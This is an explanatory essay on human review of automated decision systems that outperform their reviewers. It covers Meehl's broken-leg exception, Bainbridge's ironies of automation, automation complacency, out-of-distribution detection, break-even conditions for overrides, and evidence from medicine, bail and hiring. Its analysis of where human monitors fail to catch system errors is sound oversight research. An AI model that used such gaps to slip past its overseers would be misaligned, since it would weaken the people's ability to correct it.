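# Human reviewers as spotters of anomalies when the system is better at routine decisions

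## Why reviewers are asked to look for exceptions

Human oversight of an automated system is mostly review. A program decides a case, such as a scan, a loan application or one step in a longer computer task, and a person examines the decision and may override it, which means replacing it with another. This clearly makes sense when the reviewer is the better judge, but on a growing number of tasks the reviewer no longer is. A reviewer is outclassed when the system makes fewer errors than they do on typical cases.

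A common proposal is that when a system is better at routine decisions, its human reviewers should stop deciding each case afresh and watch for exceptions: inputs the system was not built for, outputs that cannot be right, and changes in the world that have put the system out of date. The idea goes back to a psychologist's argument from the 1950s about when a clinician may overrule a statistical formula. The most serious objection to it dates from 1983 and concerns the operators of industrial plants.

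### A reviewer and a better system

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year students, classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system suggested a label for each recording, and the physician made the final decision. In the first block of ten recordings, the AI was right nine times, while the physicians' final answers were right 81% of the time.

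Anyone who copied all the AI's labels would have made one mistake in those ten, but the physicians averaged nearly two. Since only one of the AI's labels was wrong, the rest of their mistakes must have come from rejecting correct labels.

That test used only ten recordings, but the pattern is general. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Where the AI was better than the person, adding the person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation compared with the AI alone. Where the person was better, the combination outperformed both by nearly as much. The results varied widely across experiments, all published between 2020 and mid-2023, so the size of the loss may be different for current systems.

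The loss is partly a matter of arithmetic. In one of the pooled experiments, people and an AI system tried to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer before deciding 69%. Because there are only two possible answers, one of them is right whenever the person and the AI disagree. If their mistakes are unrelated, then in 100 reviews there are about 15 where only the person is right and about 33 where only the AI is right. A reviewer who overrides the AI at every disagreement therefore corrects 15 decisions and spoils 33, which lowers accuracy from 73% to 55%. To do better than the 73% they would get by never overriding, reviewers have to tell the 15 from the 33. Their disagreement with the AI can't help them do that, because they disagree with it in all 48.

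Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust themselves on it. In the bird-identification task from the same experiment, people scored 81%, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found something similar outside the laboratory. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, they report that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better.

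So an outclassed reviewer needs some reason for overriding other than "my answer is different". The search for exceptions is meant to supply one.

### The three things left to look for

In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) advise organisations to stop having people routinely review a stronger system and to assign them instead to handling exceptions and a few other jobs, such as specifying what the system should do. "Exception" covers several different things, which the heart-sound system helps to separate.

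One kind of exception is an unfamiliar input. The physicians learned that the AI was trained on 8,425 recordings from 1,500 people aged 0 to 21. A recording from a twelve-year-old resembles these training cases, so it is an in-distribution input. A recording from a seventy-year-old is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input because it differs from them in a way that may make the system unreliable. The AI might still label it correctly, but the 96% accuracy the physicians had read about came from tests on young people and is poor evidence of its accuracy on older patients. Reviewers can spot this kind of exception from the patient's age, even if they can't hear a murmur.

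Another kind of exception is an implausible output. If the system also reported a heart rate of 600 beats a minute, anyone would know that something had gone wrong without listening to the recording. Judging whether an output could be right without redoing the work is called a plausibility check.

Changed circumstances are harder to see in any single case. Suppose the hospital buys new digital stethoscopes that filter out low frequencies. Each recording still sounds like a heart and each label still looks reasonable, but the recordings now differ from the data the system's developers used. This mismatch is called dataset shift. It may show only across hundreds of cases, as a slow drop in the share of abnormal findings, so someone who reviews one patient at a time may be the wrong person to look for it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework written partly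 in response to the European Union's rules on human oversight, puts the task in a separate layer. A radiologist corrects individual reports as they come in, and somebody else, such as a system designer, monitors results over many cases and decides when to retrain the system.

Reviewers are asked to look for exceptions in the belief that people handle unusual cases better than machines do. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) includes a short briefing given to participants in workshops on the design of oversight jobs. The briefing reports the argument that humans make better decisions on edge cases. It adds that organisations only use AI systems that are very good at their task, which makes the remaining errors very difficult to detect. A more sceptical legal view, quoted in *The AI Act in a law enforcement context*, is that human intuition will catch only "obvious failures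 or outliers". How serious a limitation that is depends on how many of the failures that matter are obvious.

### Meehl's broken leg

Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, had published a book in 1954 comparing the predictions of experts with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas usually did at least as well. In 1957 Meehl took up the question that clinicians naturally asked next, in an article called *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*

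In the article's best-known example, a sociologist wants to predict whether a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. The sociologist's equation, which uses the professor's age, academic subject and score on an introversion test, gives a probability of 90%. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible person would abandon that estimate.

The equation has no term for broken legs because they are rare. If one professor in a thousand has a leg in plaster on a given evening, a sample of 500 professors has about a 60% chance of containing none, and a single case would be far too little data to estimate a weight. A formula fitted to past cases will therefore leave out facts that are decisive but almost never occur, even if the statistician is careful. A person can use such a fact at once because they don't need the sample to learn about broken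 legs. Everybody knows that injured people cannot walk far and that going to the cinema takes some walking.

Clinicians might have read this as permission to overrule formulas whenever a patient struck them as special. Meehl meant nearly the opposite, and listed four features that make the broken leg a safe exception. The fact is objective, and anyone who takes the trouble can establish it accurately. Its connection with the outcome is close to certain and rests on an enormous amount of common experience. It does not depend on the professor's other characteristics, since a broken leg keeps introverts and extraverts at home alike. And the inference needs no disputed theory. The ordinary clinical override of the time, in which a therapist inferred a hidden motive from an interview and predicted behaviour from the motive, failed on most of these counts. Where the case is as clear as a broken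 leg, Meehl concluded, use your head; otherwise overrule the formula "very, very seldom". (The article also proposed auditing overrides to see how they turned out.)

The test is strict when applied to the heart sounds. A physician's sense that the patient looked unwell would fail it. A nurse's note that two patients' recordings were swapped would pass, because the note can be checked, is decisive, and doesn't depend on any theory of cardiology.

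The professor in the example is ordinary on all three variables in the equation, so no program that checked those variables for oddities would flag the case. The reviewer has a piece of information the program lacks, and that advantage would remain however good the program became at using the information it has. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) makes the same point about machine learning, that people may still make high-stakes predictions long after Meehl's comparisons because they often know things that are missing from the algorithm's data.

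In Meehl's example, the sociologist can also read the equation and see that it doesn't include broken legs. A physician looking at a neural network's output has no comparable list of what the network took into account. If the network has already picked up the sign that worries the physician, overriding the output because of that sign counts it twice. Meehl's rule depends on the reviewer knowing what the system has left out, which may take work to find out with modern systems.

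### Bainbridge's objection

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied people supervising automatic control in process plants and aircraft, pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever they can't work out how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, which usually includes monitoring the automatic system.

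Bainbridge called the monitoring an "impossible task". The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. It weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge at some higher level whether they are "acceptable". If human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear on what basis the operator should accept one and refuse another.

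Bainbridge's objection applies most strongly to errors that look like good decisions. If the heart-sound system misses a faint murmur, its "normal" looks exactly like a correct "normal", and only someone who can hear the murmur could catch the mistake. The objection is weaker for the broken leg or the heart rate of 600, because spotting those takes no skill at the task itself. Read this way, the argument supports keeping reviewers for errors they can spot even when the system is better at the task, but it doesn't show what share of a system's failures are of that kind.

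Bainbridge's second argument applies to every kind of exception-spotting. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She inferred that people cannot monitor for unlikely abnormalities and that an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and that person faces the same difficulty. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good control system also hides the early signs of trouble by compensating for them, so operators can see the drift only when it is beyond control.

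The physicians in the heart-sound experiment worked with an AI that failed obviously. After the first ten recordings, Schlicker and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 60%, then to 50%, and in the last ten recordings to zero, with the sound and the picture on the screen taken from different patients. Six of the 48 physicians said they had noticed the system getting worse when asked an open question afterwards, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. By the last block, their own accuracy had fallen to 58%. However, they had been given the AI to help them classify recordings, and nobody had trained them to watch for malfunctions. The researchers list training for a clearly specified oversight role among the things still to test. The result is good evidence that people do not notice a failing system while they are judging cases, but weaker evidence about people whose whole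 job is to watch for failures.

### Four difficulties, and a different division of the work

In 2019 a group of scholars applied Bainbridge's argument to machine learning and broke it into four difficulties, which they together called "the control problem".

The first is capacity. The system may work too fast, or take in too much, for anyone to follow. In high-frequency trading, many more trades can go through while a person is still working out what has failed. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, create the same difficulty in office work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who must follow plans, tool calls and intermediate results that appear faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The half-hour limit on attention is separate and applies even when the display is simple enough to follow.

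The third difficulty is automation complacency. People who supervise a system that is nearly always right come to assume that it is right, and check it less. The 2019 paper reports this in experts as much as novices, with little sign that training removes it. It fades when the system is plainly unreliable, because people stay on their guard. The last difficulty is the loss of skill. An operator who only monitors gets no practice, and may have to take over just when something unusual has happened and the job calls for more than average skill. Mitchell and colleagues summarize this as oversight degrading the overseer. Much of the evidence on AI agents in their position paper comes from early studies and users' own reports, but Bainbridge described the same mechanism in plant operators.

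These four difficulties need different remedies. A slower display might help with capacity but would not reduce complacency. Telling reviewers to look only for exceptions partly solves the capacity problem, because they have less to work out in each case. It probably makes the attention problem worse, because exceptions are rarer than cases.

The 2019 paper therefore expresses doubt that anyone can cure the control problem and proposes ways around it. Its preferred approach is to split a large decision into parts, completely automate those that a machine does almost perfectly, and give the others to a person as real work. At a border, for example, an electronic gate can check passports while officers handle customs, which keeps them absorbed in their own work instead of supervising the gate. The paper argues that the person should be effectively barred from interfering with the machine's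 part, and in many cases perhaps should not even know its outputs. This separation would have stopped the physicians from changing correct labels.

Their worked example is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, a public insurer that covers injuries regardless of fault. It handles about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. Under a 2018 plan, a program would approve straightforward claims, such as a cut that needed stitches, and pass everything else to staff. The program could not decline claims, so no injured person would lose cover without a staff member's decision, though a mistaken approval would cost the insurer some money.

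The proposal requires the machine to do its part almost perfectly. If it is only mostly right, somebody has to monitor it and the four difficulties return. The 2019 paper treats near-perfect and "better than human" as the same standard, but a system can be better than human and still make many mistakes. The heart-sound AI beat the physicians in the first block and was still wrong once in ten. An outclassed reviewer typically works with a system like this, which is too accurate for the reviewer to second-guess but not accurate enough to run unmonitored.

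Even when the task is split, something still has to find the exceptions. In the New Zealand plan this falls to the program, which decides which claims are simple, so a strange claim that it mistakes for a simple one never reaches a person. That is tolerable there because wrongly approving a claim is the less serious mistake, but it would not be where both kinds of mistake are serious. Bainbridge had already warned that giving people and machines the tasks each does best ignores how the two work together and how people will keep their skills. There is little direct evidence on splitting tasks, since only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled had assigned separate sub-tasks to the person and the AI in advance. In those three, the combination did slightly better on average, but chance could easily explain the difference.

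### Counting catches and false alarms

Any claim that a person or program is good at spotting exceptions depends on a few numbers. One is the base rate of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which is the share of all cases that are unlike the training data. If a clinic runs 1,000 recordings through the heart-sound system in a month, and 20 of them come from patients far older than anyone in the training data, the base rate is 2%.

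The clinic also runs an OOD detector, a program that scores how unlike the training data each recording is and flags the high scores. It flags 16 of the 20 unusual recordings, a catch rate of 80%, and 98 of the 980 ordinary ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Staff therefore open 114 flagged recordings to find 16 unusual ones, and about six flags in seven are false. If the base rate, the share of recordings that are unusual, were 20% instead of 2%, the same detector would be right in two flags out of three. Staff therefore need to know the base rate, as well as the catch rate and false-alarm rate, to predict how many flags will be false.

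Both rates also depend on where the clinic sets the threshold. A lower threshold catches more unusual recordings but raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. The clinic's 20 unusual and 980 ordinary recordings make 19,600 such pairs. If the unusual recording has the higher score in 17,640 of them, the AUROC is 90%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so even a detector with an excellent AUROC can produce mostly false alarms when OOD inputs are rare.

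The same counts apply to human reviewers, provided it is clear what they are supposed to catch. Medical papers call the catch rate sensitivity, and also give specificity, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. The 97% sensitivity and 89% specificity that the physicians read about measure how well the AI finds abnormal hearts, not how well a physician finds the AI's errors. Catching OOD inputs is also different from catching errors. The system may correctly label an unfamiliar recording from a seventy-year-old and mislabel a familiar one from a twelve-year-old, and a reviewer who flags every unfamiliar recording will still miss that error.

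## Finding out on which cases the reviewer is outclassed

Whether a reviewer is outclassed depends on the reviewer, the system and the cases, so anyone redesigning a review role has to measure it first. They need to know how often reviewers are right alone, how often the system is right alone, and how often reviewers are right when they can see the system's answer. All three have to be measured on the same cases and split by type of case.

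Most studies of people working with AI don't measure how well the system performs alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons of people working with and without generative AI, and only 171 included a measurement of the AI by itself. Without that measurement, an organisation can see its staff improve without learning that the system would have done better alone.

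In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors alone were right 37.2% of the time, and the language model GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time. Doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions were right 57.5% of the time, about 20 points more than doctors alone and about 20 points less than GPT-5 alone.

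Doctors in the AI group also answered once before seeing the suggestion, which helps show where the loss occurred. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, and the doctor corrected 85 of them. Of the 69 first answers that were right, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion. So these doctors were rarely misled, but they rejected a lot of good advice. A reviewer who accepts everything would show the opposite pattern and need a different remedy, so it's worth recording first answers in any such test. However, the written cases were much tidier than a real patient's records, and doctors couldn't use anything they might have learned at the bedside.

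### The older comparisons

Psychologists were making three-way comparisons long before language models. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed them in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). In one, Lewis Goldberg had clinicians use scores on a personality questionnaire to tell neurotic patients from psychotic ones. A rule that added three of the scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time. The judges averaged 62% and the best of them reached 67%, so choosing better judges would not have closed the gap. Judges who were shown the rule still did worse than the rule.

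Leli and Filskov tested clinicians and a rule on diagnosing progressive brain damage from intelligence tests. The rule was right in 83% of cases. When clinicians saw the rule's result, accuracy rose from 63% to 68% among the less experienced and from 58% to 75% among the experienced, but both groups would have done better by copying the rule.

These results are typical. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) summarises two later meta-analyses. In the first, which covered 136 predictions, the mechanical method was better by at least about five percentage points in 46%, the two were close in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In the second, which covered 48 predictions, statistical methods did better in 52% and clinicians in 10%.

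Recht argues that statistical rules win such contests almost by definition, because the contests score people on averages. Suppose 100 patients have identical test scores and 80 of them have the illness. A rule that labels all 100 ill is right 80 times. A clinician who has only the same scores, and labels 90 of them ill and 10 healthy, will be right 74 times on average. Any departure from the more common answer lowers average accuracy unless the clinician is guided by something beyond the scores. Recht's argument applies when there are only a few possible outcomes and future cases resemble past ones.

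In Meehl's comparison, the clinician and the formula also had the same information, which rules out most broken-leg cases. Even where such cases can occur, they barely change average accuracy. If one case in a thousand has a decisive fact that the formula lacks, a clinician who spots every one gains at most a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy, and one mistaken override per thousand cases cancels the gain. The older studies are therefore strong evidence against re-judging routine cases but provide little evidence about how well people spot exceptions.

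### Which tasks gain from a combination

In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 standard deviations on decision tasks, where they chose among fixed options. On creation tasks, such as writing or making images, they did better by 0.19, though that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was clear. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation had no significant effect.

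Their 2026 successor covers generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies, and the overall pattern held. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the researchers treat that result as exploratory. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks.

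The pooled evidence in medicine is still thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only two eligible studies of diagnostic accuracy. They estimated that AI assistance multiplied accuracy by 1.59, but the confidence interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether assistance helped or hurt.

Some human-AI teams do better than either the person or the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people answering multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and the model GPT-4o 71%. People who discussed the questions with GPT-4o did better than either, and they improved even on questions that it could not solve by itself. Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an experiment in which people received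 the AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, these people did worse than people working alone. A reviewer who receives a finished decision is in a similar position. GPT-4o is far weaker than current systems, so the gain from conversation may not carry over to them.

Another successful arrangement combines separate human and AI judgments instead of having a person review the AI's answer, so nobody can be swayed by that answer or overrule it. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) pooled diagnoses that physicians and language models had made independently on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups outperformed individual physicians, single models, and groups made up only of physicians or only of models.

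### What an overall average hides

The system can be better on average even when the person still has something to add. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) proves that an algorithm can be more accurate than an expert who has relevant information the algorithm lacks, because the expert may use that information badly or make more mistakes elsewhere. Finding out where the expert's information helps requires breaking down the results.

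*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the model GPT-5-mini with members of the public on questions from nine sources. Excluding one source on which the AI was nearly perfect, the AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the majority vote of the human participants on 49.9%. People did better on only one source, a set of 60 deception-detection questions called Hidden Agenda, where they led by 83.3% to 81.7%, a difference of one question.

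On 8.9% of questions the AI was wrong and the people were right, so sending exactly those questions to people would have added about nine points. But those questions were scattered. Xu and colleagues tried sending people the questions on which the AI's confidence was low, and gained only 0.4 points. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception questions its confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance. The content of a question may be a better guide. In Hidden Agenda, people tended to catch social manipulation while the AI caught technical threats.

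Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, show how to find promising groups of cases without guessing at their content. They look for cases that every available algorithm treats alike and test whether experts can still tell them apart. They applied this to 500 chest X-rays, which three radiologists and eight leading algorithms had checked for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse in 148 of the X-rays, and the radiologists could identify some of the patients in this group without a collapse. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of those without a collapse.

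That alone does not make the radiologist the better decision-maker on those 148 X-rays. The published rates imply that 106 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The radiologist therefore cleared 18 healthy patients and missed 17 ill ones, which leaves the number of errors almost unchanged. The radiologists clearly saw something the algorithms did not use, but whether they should decide these cases depends on how much worse it is to miss a collapsed lung than to report one that isn't there.

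### Outcomes that nobody records

All these comparisons require the right answer for every case, but whether anyone finds out that answer often depends on the decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a bank, which never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

When the bank tests a lending program on past loans, it can use only applicants whom a loan officer approved. If the officer turned some people down because of something alarming at the interview, and the program would have approved them, the test leaves out the program's worst mistakes. It leaves out the officer's mistakes if the officer rejected good applicants out of prejudice. The test can therefore be biased in favour of either the program or the officer. This bias is harder to correct when the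 officer knew things that are not in the records, which is also when the officer is most likely to be useful.

The distortion can be large enough to reverse a prediction. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) which patients needed a blocked artery opened or bypassed. The answer was known only for patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test. Doctors usually send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for that test only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and a model trained on them learns that false association.

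The models scored a tested patient who needed treatment above one who did not 74–77% of the time. They scored an untested patient who went on to have a serious cardiac event above one who did not only 38–48% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Nobody knew the state of the untested patients' arteries, so the two figures use different outcomes and are not strictly comparable. Still, a hospital that compared its doctors with these models on tested patients alone would learn little about how they compare on the patients its doctors send home.

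Randomisation solves part of the problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendation in about half of cases, chosen at random. Nobody can count how often the judge demanded bail from people who would have behaved well without it, but random assignment makes the share of such people about the same in both groups. If the judge releases more of them without bail when the recommendation is available, the judge must be demanding bail from correspondingly fewer. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in errors between the groups, though not the total in either.

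The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. No group in the trial had its cases decided by the algorithm alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for its performance. Even so, the algorithm did worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, largely because it recommended bail too often. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Whether a judge is outclassed evidently varies with the court and the algorithm, so an organisation cannot take the answer from someone else's study.

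### A worked example

Imagine that a clinic tests its heart-sound system on 1,000 recordings and gives every patient an ultrasound scan so no outcome is missing. Physicians classify each recording first without the system's label and then with it. Before looking at the results, the clinic sorts the recordings into three types, using only facts that staff know when a recording comes in. The invented results below show how many recordings of each type the physicians and the system classified correctly.

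| Type of recording | Number | Physician alone | System alone | Physician with system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear, natural heart valves | 850 | 697 (82%) | 816 (96%) | 782 (92%) |
| Noisy, natural heart valves | 100 | 70 (70%) | 80 (80%) | 76 (76%) |
| Mechanical heart valve | 50 | 40 (80%) | 25 (50%) | 33 (66%) |
| All recordings | 1,000 | 807 (80.7%) | 921 (92.1%) | 891 (89.1%) |

The system does no better than a coin toss on patients with mechanical valves, which click and were not in its training data. A clinic that looked only at the bottom row would miss this and might reasonably remove the physician. If the system decided the first two types and physicians decided the third, the valve patients, without seeing the system's label, 936 recordings would be classified correctly, 45 more than when physicians review everything. Only seven of those 45 come from the valve patients,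 and the other 38 come from physicians no longer changing correct labels on ordinary recordings.

The clinic can make this change with a simple rule, since the patient's notes list the valve. Physicians don't need to notice that a recording is unusual or dispute the system's readings of ordinary ones. But the clinic needs enough cases of each type to trust the split. With ten valve patients and the same percentages, physicians would get eight right and the system five, which could easily be chance. A clinic that tried dozens of splits would probably find some in which physicians did better by luck.

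The table also has rows only for the types of recording that somebody thought to separate. If the system fails on a rare condition that nobody listed, those failures are among the 34 errors on clear recordings. The reviewers' remaining work on ordinary recordings is to find such conditions, so that the clinic can test them and add a row for each.

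## When overriding the system helps

The clinic's physicians lost accuracy on clear recordings because they changed more correct labels than wrong ones. Any reviewer who can override a system will make some changes of both kinds. A short calculation shows how selective reviewers must be for their overrides to do more good than harm, and why this gets harder as the system improves.

### The break-even condition

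Suppose a system chooses between two answers and is wrong on a share *e* of cases. The reviewer overrides a share *s* of its errors and a share *f* of its correct decisions. With only two possible answers, overriding an error always repairs it and overriding a correct decision always spoils it. The reviewer therefore repairs *s·e* of all cases and spoils *f·(1 − e)*, and overriding raises accuracy only if

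*s·e > f·(1 − e)*.

A system that is wrong on 2% of 10,000 cases makes 200 errors and 9,800 correct decisions. If a reviewer overrides half the errors and 2% of the correct decisions, they repair 100 errors but create 196, and accuracy falls from 98% to about 97%. This happens even though they are 25 times as likely to override an error as a correct decision. To avoid lowering accuracy, they could override at most 100 of the 9,800 correct decisions, or about 1%.

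The table shows how the same reviewer (*s* = 50%, *f* = 2%) would affect 10,000 decisions by better and worse systems.

| System's error rate | Errors repaired | Errors created | Net change in correct decisions | Break-even *f* |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 50 | 198 | −148 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 100 | 196 | −96 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 250 | 190 | +60 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 500 | 180 | +320 | 5.6% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 160 | +840 | 12.5% |

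Overriding the system helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the 2% example, 100 of the 296 overrides were right. An organisation that learns how the overridden cases turned out can check this without knowing how many errors the reviewer missed.

If a reviewer overrides the system at every disagreement, as in the hotel-review example, and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's, then *s* is the reviewer's accuracy and *f* is their error rate. The condition then holds only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system.

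The same reviewer can still help if they override only where the system is likely to be wrong. Suppose staff can identify 500 of the 10,000 cases in advance, for example by their unusual recording device, and these contain 100 of the 200 errors. The system is then wrong on 20% of the suspect cases and about 1% of the rest. Among the suspect cases, the reviewer corrects 50 errors and creates eight, a gain of 42. Among the other 9,500, they correct 50 and create 188, a loss of 138. Limiting the reviewer to the suspect cases turns an overall loss of 96 into a gain of 42 with no improvement in skill, although 150 of the original errors remain.

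With more than two possible answers, the condition is stricter, because a reviewer can correctly reject the system's answer but replace it with another wrong one. If only half of their replacements for wrong answers are right, the break-even *f* halves.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

Suppose that missing an abnormal heart does ten times as much harm as reporting a healthy one as abnormal. The clinic then has to consider each direction of override separately. When a physician changes "normal" to "abnormal", each repair prevents a miss and each spoiled decision creates a false report. If a miss costs *M* and a false report costs *A*, these overrides are worth making when

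*s·e·M > f·(1 − e)·A*,

where *e*, *s* and *f* now describe only the recordings that the system labelled normal. If *e* is still 2% and *s* 50%, the break-even *f* rises from about 1% to about 10%, and the physician needs to be right in only a little more than one override in eleven. For changes from "abnormal" to "normal" the costs swap places. With the same error rate and catch rate, the break-even *f* falls to about 0.1%, and more than ten overrides in eleven have to be right.

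It can therefore make sense to let a reviewer who is less accurate than the system raise alarms freely but rarely dismiss them. When the radiologist cleared patients in whom all eight algorithms had reported a collapsed lung, the decision was right only about half the time. That is far too low if missing a collapsed lung is much worse than raising a false alarm.

### Too many exceptions

Dawes, Faust and Meehl described the same problem in 1989. When clinicians were free to overrule a statistical rule, they found too many exceptions, and more of their changes were wrong than right. The three psychologists thought that clinicians might do better than the rule alone if they overruled it less often, but nobody had properly tested this.

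Meehl proposed checking whether clinicians' confidence was justified. Whenever clinicians disagree with the formula, they record how sure they are before anyone knows the outcome. Once enough outcomes are known, the organisation checks how often the clinicians were right at each level of confidence, then allows overrides only where highly confident clinicians have proved right.

Suppose a reviewer disagrees with a system 200 times. In 160 of those cases they are "fairly sure", and they are right in 56. In the other 40 they are "certain", and they are right in 30. Overriding the system every time they disagree would correct 86 decisions and spoil 114, while overriding it only when certain would correct 30 and spoil 10. The reviewer can do this exercise on paper before they have any power to override.

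The audit needs many cases, though. Someone who is right in seven overrides out of ten may just be lucky, since coin flips would do at least that well about 17% of the time. The audit also needs outcomes, which can't always be observed. For example, a judge who detains a defendant against the system's advice never learns whether the defendant would have returned to court.

A simpler restraint is to limit overrides. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* with 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine company whose AI system decides how much of each product to stock. They randomly assigned workers to have no overrides, unrestricted overrides, or a limit of two downward changes per machine. Unrestricted overrides cut stock by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. Workers with the limit cut stock by 1.28% without reducing sales,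 because they made better choices about which products to change. Experienced workers benefited most from the limit.

This is good evidence for the 1989 conjecture, at least in one company. However, a fixed limit on overrides suits a system with a steady error rate. On a day when the system malfunctions, its error rate is high and the reviewer should override many of its decisions, so a reviewer with a fixed limit also needs some way to stop the system or call for help.

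### Bail judges and hiring managers

Two large studies found that most overrides in ordinary work were unhelpful. Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A points-based algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

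A judge who releases fewer people may see less misconduct without being better at judging risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the results of very lenient judges, who released nearly everyone.

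Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. The researchers estimated that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but that share is very uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. By their main estimate, releasing everybody would have produced a misconduct rate of 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among the people the judges released.

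The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm were probably not just lucky. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to show reliably who was good. An organisation that wants to use Meehl's audit to license individual reviewers may therefore need a long time to collect enough cases.

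Pressure to follow the algorithm doesn't necessarily help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct by defendants changed little.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that had introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they liked. With the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer, a useful gain in jobs where the median worker stays 99 days. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant and passed over another with a better colour.

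Across 445 managers and 91,000 hires, managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, after adjustments for the applicants and the local job market. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have had better hires. Some passed-over applicants were hired at the same place in a later month, so they could be compared more directly with the people chosen over them. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate was too uncertain to mean much.

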